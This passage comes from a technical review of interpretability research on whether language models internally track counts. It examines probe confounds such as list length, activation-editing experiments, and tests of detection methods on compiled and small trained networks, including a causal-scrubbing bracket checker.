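The vectors need not contain the position itself. If an attention head spreads its weight evenly over the prompt, the n apples together receive n/(30 + n) of it, which rises from 0.09 for three apples to 0.33 for fifteen. Over that range, a straight line fitted to these fractions explains 99% of the variance in n. Venkatesh's probe on Llama-3.2-1B does about as well after the first layer, so a single head with evenly spread attention could account for that score. A network with random weights can spread its attention almost evenly, so this would not require any learning.

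Venkatesh has no control that separates count from length. The probe trains on 12 of the 13 prompts and predicts the one left out, but that prompt has the same relation between count and length as the others. The comparison lists of different words have the same flaw, because their count is also their length. Venkatesh checked that every word was exactly one token to make sure that split words were not causing the errors, but this also guarantees that length tracks the count perfectly.

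At the embedding layer, before any attention, the probe's R² (the share of variance it explains) was −0.17, and Venkatesh concludes that the count emerges during the model's computation. This result is not a control, because every prompt ends with the same token and all 13 embedding vectors there should therefore be identical. For each prompt, a probe with identical inputs can only predict the average of the other 12 counts, which gives an R² of 1 − (13/12)², or −0.17. The score shows that the embedding contains neither the count nor the length, and both could appear in the next layer.

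The prompts with nine apples and a banana could have shown whether the probe reads list length or the number of apples. A probe trained on the apple lists would return ten in the first case and nine in the second. Venkatesh gave the models these prompts but reports no probe readings for them.

The lists of common words that Ait Hou and colleagues used for their probes have a similar problem, because in their examples a list of five words is five tokens long and a list of eleven is eleven. The number of tokens follows the number of items less closely in their lists of random strings, where eleven strings took 49 tokens. They mention testing the Qwen 32B probe on other kinds of list but give no figures.

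### When the probe does the adding

A probe that ignores length may still do the counting itself. Suppose a model's vector for "distribution" has one coordinate for each letter, set to 1 if that letter is an "i" and to 0 otherwise. The second, sixth and tenth coordinates are 1. A linear probe that gives every coordinate a weight of one adds the coordinates and returns 3, although the vector has no coordinate for the total.

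Datta and colleagues kept the words in their training and test sets separate, so their probes could not succeed by memorising each word's count. For this reason they did not run Hewitt and Liang's control task with random labels. They were right that it would have added little, because no probe can predict random labels for new words. But neither precaution rules out a probe that adds up the letters itself, since such a probe would also work on new words. The probe could also use word length, since longer words tend to contain more of any given letter.

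The results therefore show that the models' vectors contain enough information about spelling to work out a count. This is not enough to establish Datta and colleagues' conclusion that the models "frequently compute the correct answer internally".

Researchers can also do part of the counting when they choose which vectors to read. Garcia gave Qwen3-8B passages about animals, asked how many of one kind they mentioned, and applied the probe to the average of the vectors at those mentions. Finding the mentions is a large part of counting them. If Garcia had added the vectors instead of averaging them, the probe would almost certainly have succeeded. With a vector of (2, 1) for every "cat", three cats would give (6, 3) and twelve would give (24, 12). The average would be (2, 1) in both cases, so Garcia's probe needs the network to have made the mentions' vectors differ, for example by encoding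 how many other cats came before each one.

### Correcting the model's own count

A probe can also turn a wrong internal count into a right one. If a model's internal counter rises by 1.2 for each item, it reads 6 after five items and 12 after ten. A probe trained on the true counts would learn to multiply the counter by 5/6 and would return 5 and 10. If the model answered "12" for a list of ten, its answer would match its internal count, but the probe's reading of 10 would suggest that the model represented the right number and failed to output it.

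A probe trained on the true counts can hide an error in the model's own count, because it learns whatever rule best maps the model's vectors to the correct labels. Llama 3.1 70B undercounts, and its internal count could in principle rise too slowly while a probe still recovered the true count from it. The logit lens is less vulnerable to this problem because it isn't trained on the true counts. In the middle layers of two Qwen models and Gemma 27B, it favored the correct second digit, which makes a simple miscalibration less likely in those three models.

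### A count after one layer

Garcia's probe on the averaged vectors already had an R² of 0.977 at layer 0. Layer 0 here is probably the output of the first layer rather than the embedding, because another probe at layer 0 could read the count from the prompt's last token, whose embedding should be the same each time. If so, the network had moved information between tokens only once by that point.

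A probe can reach an R² of 0.977 on this task without recovering the exact count. The passages mentioned the animal 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 or 12 times, equally often, and with counts this widely spread, even inexact estimates can explain most of the variance. The score corresponds to a typical error of about 0.58, so rounding the probe's estimate would give the right number only about 60% of the time. At layer 3, the R² was 0.997 and the typical error about 0.21, so rounding would work almost every time. On easy prompts, with counts of one to three, R² rose from 0.664 at layer 0 to 0.949 at the best layer.

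Garcia used the same type of probe at every layer, so the probe is unlikely to explain the improvement. The improvement suggests that the network continued to refine its information about the count after the first layer. Passage length can't explain the result either, because Garcia varied the length, the spacing of the mentions and the number of other animals separately from the count. Probes trained on shuffled labels had an average R² of −0.042.

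It is less clear how much of the score at layer 0 depends on anything the model learned. Garcia does not report results for the same probe on an untrained copy of the network, or on the words of the passage without a network. If either had scored close to 0.977, the layer 0 score would be weak evidence about the trained model. A low score would show that the probe depended on the model's training, though it would leave other questions open.

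A similar objection has come up in research on models that process images as well as text. In *Counting Circuits*, Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) criticise an earlier probing study for using very simple synthetic images. They say a linear probe can easily exceed 99% accuracy on such images before the model has processed them. They make this claim in their review of earlier work, without an experiment or citation to support it.

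The 99% figure is plausible for some images. If every dot covers 50 pixels and no dots overlap, seven dots darken 350 pixels, and a probe only has to add up the dark pixels and divide by 50. Dots of different sizes would make this harder. The figure is therefore best treated as a reason to run the baseline rather than as a measured result that carries over to text.

### Right where the model is wrong

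Researchers sometimes count the cases in which the probe is right and the model is wrong. An accurate probe and an inaccurate model will produce many such cases even if their errors are unrelated. On the 520 lists of common words, the probe for OLMo 32B was right 96.2% of the time and the model was wrong 69.8% of the time. If the two were independent, the probe would be right and the model wrong on

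0.962 × (1 − 0.302) = 0.671,

or 67.1% of the lists. The observed share was 66.5%. A short program that counted the words without looking at the model would have been right on all 363 lists that OLMo got wrong.

Ait Hou and colleagues point this out themselves, and the calculation comes within about two percentage points for all seven models. The last column of the table is for a different probe, which they trained to predict the number the model gave instead of the true count:

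| Model | Probe right, model wrong: expected if independent | Observed | Model's wrong number read correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 39% | 38% | 55% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 27% | 25% | 45% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 11% | 10% | 44% |
| R1-Distill Qwen 32B | 56% | 56% | 40% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 56% | 55% | 67% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 67% | 67% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52% | 52% | 76% |

Before rounding, the observed share is slightly below the expected one for every model, because the probes do a little worse when the model is wrong. For Qwen 32B, the probe was right on 95% of the lists that the model counted correctly and 85% of those it didn't. Some list lengths may be harder for both the probe and the model, or both may rely on the same noisy internal count, which would be evidence that the probe reads something the model uses. Comparing the probe's accuracy when the model is right and when it is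 wrong, for lists of the same length, would help to distinguish these explanations.

### Controls on the wrong answers

Ait Hou and colleagues therefore rely on the probe's accuracy when the model is wrong, which was at least 85%. Always guessing the most common true count among a model's errors would have scored only 11% to 26%, so the result does not come from errors clustering at a few lengths. Their shuffled-label control rules out the possibility that the probe fit the labels by chance. It does not rule out that the probe relied on length, because such a probe would also fail with shuffled labels.

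The probe for the model's own wrong number tests whether the vector contains anything besides the answer the model is about to give. It was right only 40% to 76% of the time, much less often than the probe for the true count. Ait Hou and colleagues consider the contrast clearest for Qwen and weaker for OLMo and Llama.

Part of this difference may come from how the models write numbers. Qwen and Gemma produce two-digit numbers one digit at a time. When Qwen is about to answer "12", the vector at this position only has to determine the "1", so a probe might not find the whole number there.

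Llama has a single token for "12", so its output layer must get the whole number from this vector. Yet the probe recovered Llama's wrong answers only 76% of the time, while the other probe recovered the true count 96% of the time. A linear probe can therefore miss the number a model is about to output and still find one it won't output, so how easily a probe can read a number is a poor guide to how much the model relies on it.

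Ait Hou and colleagues also trained a probe on Qwen 32B using only lists of 3 to 10 items and tested it on lists of 11 to 15. It was never right, and its average reading stayed near 9.9 at every longer length. When they trained it on the full range except one length, it read the omitted length correctly more than 70% of the time for lengths of 11 to 14. The probe could therefore estimate an unseen length that fell between those in its training data, but not one that was longer than all of them.

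This result counts against the simplest length leaks. If the vector contained 30 + n as a plain number, the probe's readings and the weight from an evenly spread attention head should both have kept rising after ten. But the result counts equally against a simple running total. The vector could still encode length in a more complicated form that a linear probe can read only within the range it was trained on.

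*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* reports a related failure in six other models. It fitted probes on sequences short enough for each model to count reliably and applied them to longer ones. At the earliest layer tested, the probes' readings rose by only 0.3 to 0.5 for each extra item in five models and by 0.06 in the sixth. This might be because the models' internal counts break down at about the length where their answers do, or because the probes' training examples ended at that length. Qwen 32B's probe levelled off at ten because its training lists stopped at ten, although the model still counted three quarters of the twelve-item lists correctly.

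### Testing against a stated alternative

Hewitt and Liang's 2019 control checks whether a probe has memorised its labels. A later critique is that a method might also find something in a network that had learned nothing. The critique is named after a neuroscience study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. They found apparent brain activity in response when they did not correct for the number of comparisons.

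In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Méloux and colleagues argue that probes and other interpretability methods can explain networks with random weights as convincingly as trained ones. They propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against explicit alternatives.

By that standard, shuffled labels are an easy test for a counting probe to pass. They test whether the vectors are unrelated to the count, which is unlikely when every extra item makes the prompt longer. More serious possibilities are that the vectors encode only the prompt's length, or that an untrained network would give the same reading. Venkatesh, Garcia, and Ait Hou and colleagues do not report tests on untrained networks.

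The mixed sequences in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* help test whether a probe for the count is detecting only sequence length. A target item appears k times among other items in a sequence of length L, and k and L vary independently. Six targets might appear in a sequence of 12 items or 20, so length alone does not reveal the count. Across the six models, R² ranged from 0.70 to 0.99 for count probes and from 0.37 to 1.00 for length probes.

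The two probes read nearly perpendicular directions, with cosines between 0.01 and 0.42 in absolute value, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same line. This is limited evidence, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. The stronger evidence is that a probe could read the count when length no longer reliably predicted it.

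The probe's readings were also much less exact than on lists of identical items. After rounding, they were right 19% to 29% of the time and within one of the right number 43% to 86% of the time. The models' own answers were right 10% to 48% of the time. The probe gave the exact count more often than the model did in three of the six models and less often in the other three. These results suggest that the models represent roughly how many targets there are, but in half the models they provide no evidence of a more exact count than the one in the answer.

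The probes trained on sequences of identical items did not work on the mixed sequences. The probes may have relied on sequence length, or the models may represent the count differently in the two tasks. Either way, success on identical items does not show that a probe can read counts in general.

### Which readings hold up

Garcia's result is the strongest evidence that a count distinct from length reaches the position where the model answers. In a test with counts of one to nine, a probe at the last token of the prompt was right 98.7% of the time, while the model was right 13.7% of the time when it had to choose among the nine digits. The probe was therefore right on more than 98% of the prompts the model got wrong, even if all the probe's errors were among them. Because this probe reads a single position, nobody has to locate the animals in the prompt for it.

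When the model could choose any token, it did not begin its response with a digit on any of the 600 prompts, so the wrong digits in this test are not answers it would normally have given. The result still shows that the count is readable before the model answers, but it is weaker evidence that the model would go on to answer wrongly.

Ait Hou and colleagues have better evidence about real wrong answers, since their models generated the numbers freely. Their controls rule out luck and clustered errors, and the failure to extrapolate makes the simplest length leak unlikely. A more complicated length leak is still possible, and running their probe on lists of random strings, with token length and item count varied separately, would test for it. The probe may also be correcting a wrong internal count.

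The mixed sequences are evidence that six models keep a rough count, and the letter probes are evidence that models represent information about spelling. Venkatesh's near-perfect readings show only that the vectors track something that grows with the list. They should not count as evidence that the models had the right answer and failed to express it, unless the same probe also reads nine when one of ten apples is replaced with a banana.

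## Does changing the internal count change the answer?

A model may not use its own count even if a probe can read it. Researchers have tested this by changing the count inside language models, and the results depend heavily on where they change it. Changing the direction that a probe reads at the last token has usually had no effect, even in models that count correctly. Changing the count at the items, or where the model compares it with a target, has often affected the output.

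### A count direction that the output layer barely reads

Garcia's claim that the output layer barely reads the count rests on a measurement in Qwen3-8B. The output layer has one row of weights for each token, and the score for "7" is the dot product of its row with the final vector. Moving the vector at right angles to that row therefore cannot change the score. Garcia compared a probe's count direction w with the row e of each number token by computing

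|cos| = |w·e| / (‖w‖ ‖e‖),

which is 0 for directions at right angles and 1 for directions along the same line. The average was 0.016, and it was at most 0.032 at every layer. Random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions average about 0.012, so the count direction was hardly closer to the number rows than chance. A probe for the token that the model was about to produce scored 0.115, so the method can detect alignment where it exists. El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026), in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, make a similar claim about models that process images as well as text.

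A low cosine between the count direction in an early layer and the row used to score a digit is little evidence about whether the count affects the answer, because later layers can move the count into another direction. Suppose an early vector is (count, 0), a later layer copies the first coordinate into the second, and the digit's row is (0, 1). The early count direction is at right angles to the row, yet the digit's score depends entirely on the count. Garcia partly addresses this by also testing the last five layers, where four types of probe gave cosines between 0.011 and 0.040.

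A single count direction is a poor guide to which digit the model will output. To answer correctly, a model has to score one digit above the other eight. In Qwen3-8B, the unembedding rows for the nine digits point in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.735 between them, so moving along a single direction tends to raise or lower all nine scores together. A model that picks the right digit probably relies on other directions as well.

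Garcia's own results suggest that a low cosine does not prevent correct answers. On varied everyday prompts, such as a description of a park followed by a question about how many dogs it mentioned, the model answered correctly 88.7% of the time. The cosine was 0.015, about the same as for the artificial passages, where the model usually failed. The model could write up to 15 tokens on the everyday prompts, so it may have reached some answers in steps.

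### Does retraining reveal the count or teach it?

Garcia next retrained only the output rows for the digits 1 to 9, which contain 9 × 4,096 = 36,864 weights. When the model had to choose among these digits, its accuracy rose from 13.7% to 60.7%. Garcia concludes that the count was already present and that the digit rows were the obstacle.

Nine trainable rows applied to a fixed vector are a linear probe with nine classes. Garcia trained them on prompts labelled with the true count, so their success is further evidence that the count is decodable, but it does not show that the original model could use the count.

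The new rows also worked only for the kind of prompt Garcia trained them on. Rows trained on the artificial passages reduced accuracy on chat prompts from 91% to about 46%. With rows trained on everyday prompts, the model scored 18.0% on the artificial passages, slightly below the unmodified model's 20.7%. If retraining had only connected an existing count to the output, we might expect the connection to work for both kinds of prompt.

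When the model could produce any token, retraining lowered its accuracy from 7.2% to 0%. In a related test, none of the retrained model's responses contained a digit in the first eight tokens. The model failed mostly because words and punctuation outscored the digits. Garcia trained another set of rows to outscore those tokens too, and the right digit then had the highest score of all 152,000 tokens on 60.3% of prompts.

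A larger change did work in free generation. Garcia used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps a model's original weights and trains a small addition to them. Adapting the query and value matrices in all 36 layers took 7.67 million trainable weights and raised accuracy to an average of 83.1% over five runs trained on a mixture of tasks. Garcia attributes the improvement to the adapted attention carrying the existing count to the output layer. As evidence, Garcia reports that the correct digit's typical rank among all tokens at the last layer improved from about 55,000th to first.

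If that explanation were correct, adaptations that made the digit easier for the output layer to read should also have produced more right answers. Garcia adapted different parts of the network in turn, with one run for each:

| Part adapted | Accuracy in free generation | Rank of the right digit at the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 67.0% | 14 |
| Keys | 49.5% | 1 |
| Values | 68.0% | 229 |
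| Attention output | 87.0% | 22 |
| MLP blocks | 96.0% | 3,384 |
| Queries and values | 63.5% | 9 |

The most accurate version had the worst rank, and the least accurate had the best. Garcia attributes the MLP version's success to a general gain in capacity, but that could also explain the attention version's success. Either could have learned a new way to count from its training examples. A better test would change the early count in the adapted model and check whether its answers changed to match.

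### Where models lose count

Such edits are easier to interpret if we know which lists a model can count. Dai and Fan, in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, measured this for 205 models. They used strings of identical items, such as the letter "a" repeated and separated by commas, and tested each length in ascending order. A model's counting capacity is the length beyond which most of its answers are wrong.

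In every measurement that reached a clear result, the model eventually lost count. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627, although the tests could have continued to 3,000. Accuracy typically fell from above 80% to below 20% over a range one-tenth the size of the capacity. Claude Fable 5, for instance, made only a few isolated errors up to 317 items and then failed within a narrow range. Capacity also depended on the symbols. One leading model could count 89 letters separated by commas but only 19 separated by section signs.

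Some wrong answers still depended on the true count. In one test, Gemini 3.7 Flash made 47 errors on counts past its capacity, and 32 of those answers were exactly 100 too low. The model must have tracked most of the count to make this error, and its answers show this without a probe.

### Editing the last token

Dai and Fan then examined six open-weight models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. They began with lists the models could count and changed the probe's reading at the last token of the prompt.

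In about 1,500 runs of this and related edits, the answer stayed the same at nearly every layer tested. The only exception was gpt-oss-120b, where extreme edits in the last two layers sometimes produced the same wrong number, whatever the target. The edits were large enough to matter. In one model, changing the reading by 20 moved the vector more than half the distance between two real count vectors.

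Copying the entire last-layer vector from a prompt with a different count did transfer that prompt's answer in all 20 trials for each model. This was guaranteed, because the output layer receives only that vector. A more informative result is that the answer still transferred when Dai and Fan copied the vector but kept the probe's reading at its original value, so the answer depended on the rest of the vector. The probe's direction accounted for only 3% to 9% of the squared distance between two count vectors.

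Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, report a similar result for Qwen3-8B, the model that Garcia studied. They asked it to count records scattered through a long passage. A probe at the end of each record predicted how many records had appeared so far, explaining 91% of the variance. But moving the last record's vector along the probe's direction did not reliably raise or lower the answer, even though the model had answered all ten test prompts correctly.

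A model that counts correctly can contain a direction that encodes the count but has no effect on the answer. Finding such a direction in a model that miscounts therefore does not explain the error. If editing the count at one token does not change the answer, the model may still be using a count at another token.

### Editing the items

Dai and Fan found more of an effect when they edited the vectors at the items themselves. As a model reads a list, the vector at each item carries information about how many items have appeared so far. They chose a point in the list and edited every vector from there to the end, replacing the part that varied with the count with the corresponding part from a few items earlier or later. If the answer followed the edit completely, shifting the count by four would change the answer by four, giving a slope of 1.

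| Model | Layer edited | Change in answer per item of shift | Random direction | Last token only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 11 of 24 | 0.43 | −0.07 | −0.01 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 17 of 36 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 14 of 30 | 0.52 | −0.24 | 0.00 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 12 of 52 | 0.07 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 19 of 40 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19 of 80 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

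The answer moved in the right direction in the first three models, but by only a fifth to a half of the shift in the internal count. It barely moved in the other three. Dai and Fan tested only four layers in each model, so they may have missed the layers where those three use the count.

Even in the models that responded, the effect depended on which layer was edited. Edits at the first layer tested had no effect, probably because later layers recomputed the count from the unedited tokens. Edits near the last layer also had no effect, because the model had already gathered the information it needed for its answer.

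Like many of the probes, this edit cannot separate count from position, because the two are equal in a list of identical items. The result shows that three models use something that tracks the count, but not that they would use it to count apples in a list that also contains bananas.

A second experiment tested whether the models could continue counting from an altered state. Suppose one list has 20 items and another has 30. The researchers replace the vectors of the last few items in the shorter list with those from the end of the longer one, add five more items to the shorter list, and ask for the total. The text contains 25 items, but a model that continues from the copied state should answer "35".

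In the three models that had responded to the first edit, copying in vectors from a list with a different count often changed the answer to exactly the number those vectors predicted. This happened in 10 of 13 cases for gpt-oss-20b, 9 of 20 for Gemma and 7 of 18 for gpt-oss-120b. Copying a list's own vectors back into it, or copying from a list with the same count, did not change the answer. This is strong evidence that these vectors carry a running count, because the answer changed with them even when the text implied a different number.

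The state was spread over several items. In gpt-oss-20b, the researchers had to copy the last eight, and copying one, two or four had no effect. In *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025) used repeated words and images, and developed a tool called CountScope to interpret the numerical information inside models. They found information about an item's place in the count in smaller units, individual tokens and visual features, and could extract it and transfer it to other contexts. The two studies used different models and tasks, so both results could be right. Che and colleagues object that the CountScope study does not explain the circuit that does the counting.

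### What remains after a model loses count

Both kinds of evidence for a working count disappeared once the number of items exceeded a model's capacity. Beyond that point, shifting the count at the items changed the answer by at most 0.1 per item. No probe at any tested layer gave the exact count more than 11% of the time, which was less accurate than the models' own answers. At the last layer, the probes' readings fell as the true count rose.

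Together, the poor readings and the failed edits suggest that the models had lost the exact count, though the readings alone are not conclusive because Dai and Fan fitted these probes only on shorter lists. If a detection method reported the exact number, researchers would therefore need evidence that the number came from the model.

A mathematical analysis suggests one reason why long lists are harder. Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm*, study a network with a single attention head and no MLP block. If every item in the list counts, attention moves the output along a straight line, and after n items it has covered the fraction

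n / (n + γ),

where γ is the weight on a final marker relative to the weight on one item. With γ = 100, going from one item to two moves the output by 0.0097 of the line's length, but going from 100 to 101 moves it by only 0.0025. Neighbouring counts get closer together, so a linear readout needs larger weights to separate them.

The theorems cover only this simple network, and the paper shows that a readout with a separate output for each count can avoid the growing weights. The analysis predicts that the network loses resolution gradually, which does not by itself explain why real models fail so abruptly. But it does show how a model could lose an exact count without any component suppressing it.

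### Counting through written reasoning

Models that write out their reasoning can also keep track of a count by listing items one by one, such as the records in the task used by Shan and colleagues. A model that does not number the records still has to work out which one comes next.

Shan and colleagues took the vectors from one item in such a list and copied them into the item before it. Copying the fourth item's vectors into the third, for example, should make the model skip the fourth record and write the fifth. This worked in 24 of 30 trials with Qwen3-8B and 21 of 30 with Gemma 4 E4B. When they instead copied an item's own vectors back into place, the model skipped to the same record in none of the Qwen trials and two of the Gemma trials. After a successful skip, the models almost always continued from the new place without another edit.

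The copied vectors also contained the content of the record, as Shan and colleagues acknowledge. For example, the model may have continued from the record after the one about Paris, without using the number four. This experiment shows that the vectors guide the model's progress through the list, but it is weaker evidence of an internal number than the experiment with identical items.

The final total also depended on the written list of items. When Shan and colleagues blanked out the vectors for that list, the share of correct totals fell from 97% to 1% in Qwen and from 70% to 15% in Gemma. Blanking out the original records at that stage made no difference. Listing the items depends on the model being able to tell them apart. With identical items, Dai and Fan found that turning reasoning on gave no median improvement in capacity across 77 models.

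### Counts that models use without stating them

Some of the best evidence for internal counters comes from tasks in which nobody asks for a number. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to end a line of text. In a document with lines of up to 50 characters, the model has to start a new line when the next word will not fit. It receives tokens of varying lengths and never sees a character count, so it has to work one out.

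In the main example, the current line contains 42 characters and the next word is "aluminum". With the full stop, the word needs ten more characters, so the model should start a new line. Early attention heads add up token lengths to estimate the number of characters in the line. Other heads compare this estimate with the length of earlier lines to find how much room is left. Later layers combine the result with the length of the expected next word.

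After an early layer, a linear probe could predict the character count, explaining 98.5% of the variance, even though the average vectors for different counts lay on a curve through about six dimensions rather than on a straight line. A curve lets the network keep many counts distinct without making the vectors very long, and attention can rotate the curve to compare the count with the line width.

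Gurnee and colleagues edited the count by subtracting the average vector for the original count and adding the average for another:

h′ = h − μ₄₂ + μ_c.

Changing the internal count to a new value c at the last two tokens in three early layers changed whether the model predicted a new line or "aluminum". Changing only the six dimensions of the curve was enough. This experiment used one prompt, but a broader test supports the result. Removing the same dimensions from the model's activations on text in general greatly worsened its predictions of line breaks and had little effect on its other predictions.

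They also used their explanation to predict an unusual error. Some of the counting heads normally attend to the previous line break, but they also attend to "@@", which marks a new section in records of code changes. Inserting "@@" into the example without changing the line's length drew these heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 other character pairs they tried had a moderate effect, and a new line remained the most likely prediction. Predicting an error from the supposed mechanism is a stricter test than finding a direction that happens to affect the output.

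The researchers had first tried to understand the task with probes and patching alone, and made little progress. Although they knew the true character count, they did not know which quantities to look for or where, and had not expected the model to store the line width only at line breaks. They made progress after using an unsupervised method that found recurring patterns in the model's activity.

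Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, found a similar mechanism in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They gave it instructions such as "Write a 10-word sentence ending in the word 'telescope'". The token "-word" carried the target length. Copying its vector from a prompt for a shorter sentence made the model favour the final word earlier, where the shorter sentence should end.

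This worked from about layer 4 to layer 18, after which the effect almost disappeared. Three attention heads in layer 18 read the target length from this token and respond more strongly as the sentence approaches its end.

The model also inferred lengths that the prompt did not state. Dunefsky and colleagues gave it two random strings of 30, 40 or 50 characters and let it continue a third. They then replaced the vectors at the end marks of the first two strings with vectors from strings of 10 to 24 characters. The model then predicted that the third string would end near the shorter length. These edits changed the target length, not the running count, but they show that the model compares the two to determine when to stop.

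### When a model knows the count

Whether we can reasonably say that a model knows a count depends on what the claim is meant to explain. A well-controlled probe is enough to show that the count is decodable. Showing that the model uses the count also requires that edits to it change the output roughly as predicted, while control edits have little effect. The line-break study meets this standard. The experiments with identical items meet it for three of the six models, within the range those models can count.

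To support the claim that a model knows the count but fails to state it, a study must also show that the right count affects something else the model does on that input. None of the counting studies has shown this. Garcia's interventions trained the model to give the right answer, and the studies of late overwriting changed the components that write the answer, not the count itself. When Dai and Fan tested lists that the models miscounted, changing the internal count no longer had much effect.

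The countdown task suggests a way to look for such a case. A researcher could ask a model to write a 12-word sentence and then ask how many words it had written. Suppose it wrote 12 words but answered "11". If changing its internal target or count had changed where the sentence ended, the model would have used the right number to write the sentence and then reported the wrong one. The researcher would still need to check that the same information was available when the model answered. If it was, "the model knows the count" would be a fair description, and a detection method that recovered 12 would have found something the model used but did not report.

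## Detection methods tried on networks whose workings are known

To score a detection method fairly, we need to know both the right count for a list and what the network does with that count. Researchers usually disagree about the second for language models. They have tried to avoid this problem by building networks from programs, so that they know the mechanism in advance, and by studying small trained networks until they could write down most of the algorithm.

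### From a program to weights

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a programming language limited to steps that a transformer can carry out. A RASP variable holds one value for each position in the input. Some operations change each value separately, as an MLP block does. Others correspond to attention heads and, for each position, average the values at a selected set of positions. One example program checks Shuffle-2 strings by testing whether either of its two counters ever falls below zero and whether both end at zero.

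Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, wrote a compiler that turns such programs into transformer weights. It works in six steps:

1. Draw a graph showing which of the program's operations depend on which.
2. List every value that each operation could produce.
3. Translate each operation into a small MLP block or attention head.
4. Assign these pieces to layers, so that each comes after the pieces it depends on.
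5. Reserve separate dimensions of the residual stream for each variable.
6. Write out the weight matrices.

A simple compiled network computes the fraction of symbols so far that are "x". For the input `xacx`, an MLP block marks each "x" with 1 and every other symbol with 0, giving 1, 0, 0, 1. An attention head then averages the marks up to each position, giving 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The residual stream has 14 dimensions: twelve hold the input, one holds the marks and one holds the fraction. The compiler chose the dimension that holds the fraction, so its location is known without a search.

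Tiwari and colleagues used a compiled checker for Dyck-1 as a positive control, a case where their depth probes ought to succeed. At each symbol, the program outputs whether the string so far is balanced, legal but unfinished, or illegal. They report that the probes succeeded, and they regard reading depth from this network as "conclusive evidence" that the method works.

That goes too far, because a program with these three outputs does not need the exact depth. It could use the running average described earlier, and a probe with hidden layers could then learn to multiply that average by the position to get the depth. A negative control would have helped show whether this happened. For example, the researchers could have compiled a program that only copies the current symbol and checked whether the same probes failed on it.

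Compiled networks are probably easier to read than trained ones. Each variable has its own dimensions, so a probe only has to find those. Trained networks often store more quantities than they have dimensions by letting the directions that represent them overlap, which is called superposition. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that compiled networks have no superposition and that most of their weights and activations are zero. A method that fails on a compiled network has a serious problem, but success is weak evidence that it will work on a trained one.

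### Known mechanisms with more realistic weights

Gupta and colleagues trained ordinary transformers to imitate the internal computations of compiled ones. During training, they copied a component's output from a run on one input into a run on another, made the matching change in the compiled network, and penalised the transformer if the two final outputs differed. They also swapped the outputs of components that had no counterpart in the program, and penalised any effect on the final output. Without this second penalty, such components sometimes performed part of the computation.

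One of the resulting networks computes the fraction of x's described above, and its weights are distributed much more like those of a normally trained network. Gupta and colleagues used 16 of the collection's 86 networks to score five methods for finding the components a network relies on. Edge attribution patching, which estimates the importance of each connection from gradients, did poorly. A version that averages the gradients along a path between two inputs did much better.

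McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, found a similar weakness in attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate what would happen if a component's output changed, without making the change. McCann trained five two-layer transformers to output the depth at every symbol of strings with three bracket types, and assigned roles to the parts of one of them. In three of the five networks, the estimates from attribution patching were negatively correlated with the effects McCann measured. Averaging gradients along a path gave almost perfect agreement with the measured effects, but McCann notes that this follows from a mathematical identity, so it is not evidence that the explanation of the network is right.

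Two attention heads in McCann's network had weights about as large as those of the active heads, yet removing them made almost no difference. A method based on weight size would have counted both as important.

These experiments test whether a method finds the right components. A method could find them and still misread the nesting depth they encode, so a good score here does not validate a probe.

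### Causal scrubbing on a bracket checker

In 2022, researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote down how they thought a small trained network checked brackets, then tested their explanation with a method they called causal scrubbing.

The network has three layers with two heads each. It reads a string of up to 40 round brackets in both directions at once and classifies it as balanced or unbalanced, with 99.99% accuracy on random strings. According to the researchers, its first layer computes the fraction of opening brackets between each position and the end of the string. In a balanced string, exactly half of all the brackets are opening brackets, and no ending has more opening brackets than closing ones. Two later heads check the whole string and another head checks the endings. The string `())(` passes the check on the whole string but fails the check on endings because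 its last bracket is an opening bracket.

If a head responds only to whether the two kinds of bracket are equally common, then it should not matter which string its input comes from, as long as that string gives the same answer to this question. The researchers therefore replaced each head's input with the input from a random string that agreed on the claimed property. Components that they considered unimportant received inputs from random strings with no such restriction. They then computed

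loss recovered = 1 − (L_scrubbed − L_network) / L_random.

The loss L is a penalty for giving the right answer a low probability. It was 0.0003 for the intact network and 4.30 when the researchers shuffled its outputs among the strings.

| Explanation tested | Loss recovered | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|
| Two heads compare the counts and one checks the endings | 88% | 0.52 |
| The counting heads also check that the first bracket opens | 93% | 0.30 |
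| Adds where the counting heads get their information | 88% | 0.52 |
| Adds instead how the other head checks each ending | 77% | 0.99 |
| The same, with a corrected account of first-layer attention | 84% | 0.69 |
| Details of both checks together | 72% | 1.22 |

The broad explanation was more accurate than the details. The researchers already believed that the counting heads check the opening bracket and deliberately left this out of the first version, so the rise to 93% supported their earlier analysis. But their account of how the network examines the endings was too simple. They assumed that each position in the first layer reads only itself and later brackets, but it also gives some weight to earlier ones.

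One of the researchers later acknowledged a problem with these scores. The full explanation left the network with a higher loss than a model that ignores the string and always gives the same probability. About 26% of the strings were balanced, so a model that always put the chance of balance at 26% would have a loss of

−0.26 ln 0.26 − 0.74 ln 0.74 = 0.57.

That model recovers 87% of the loss by the formula above. Three of the explanations in the table score lower, and two score only slightly higher.

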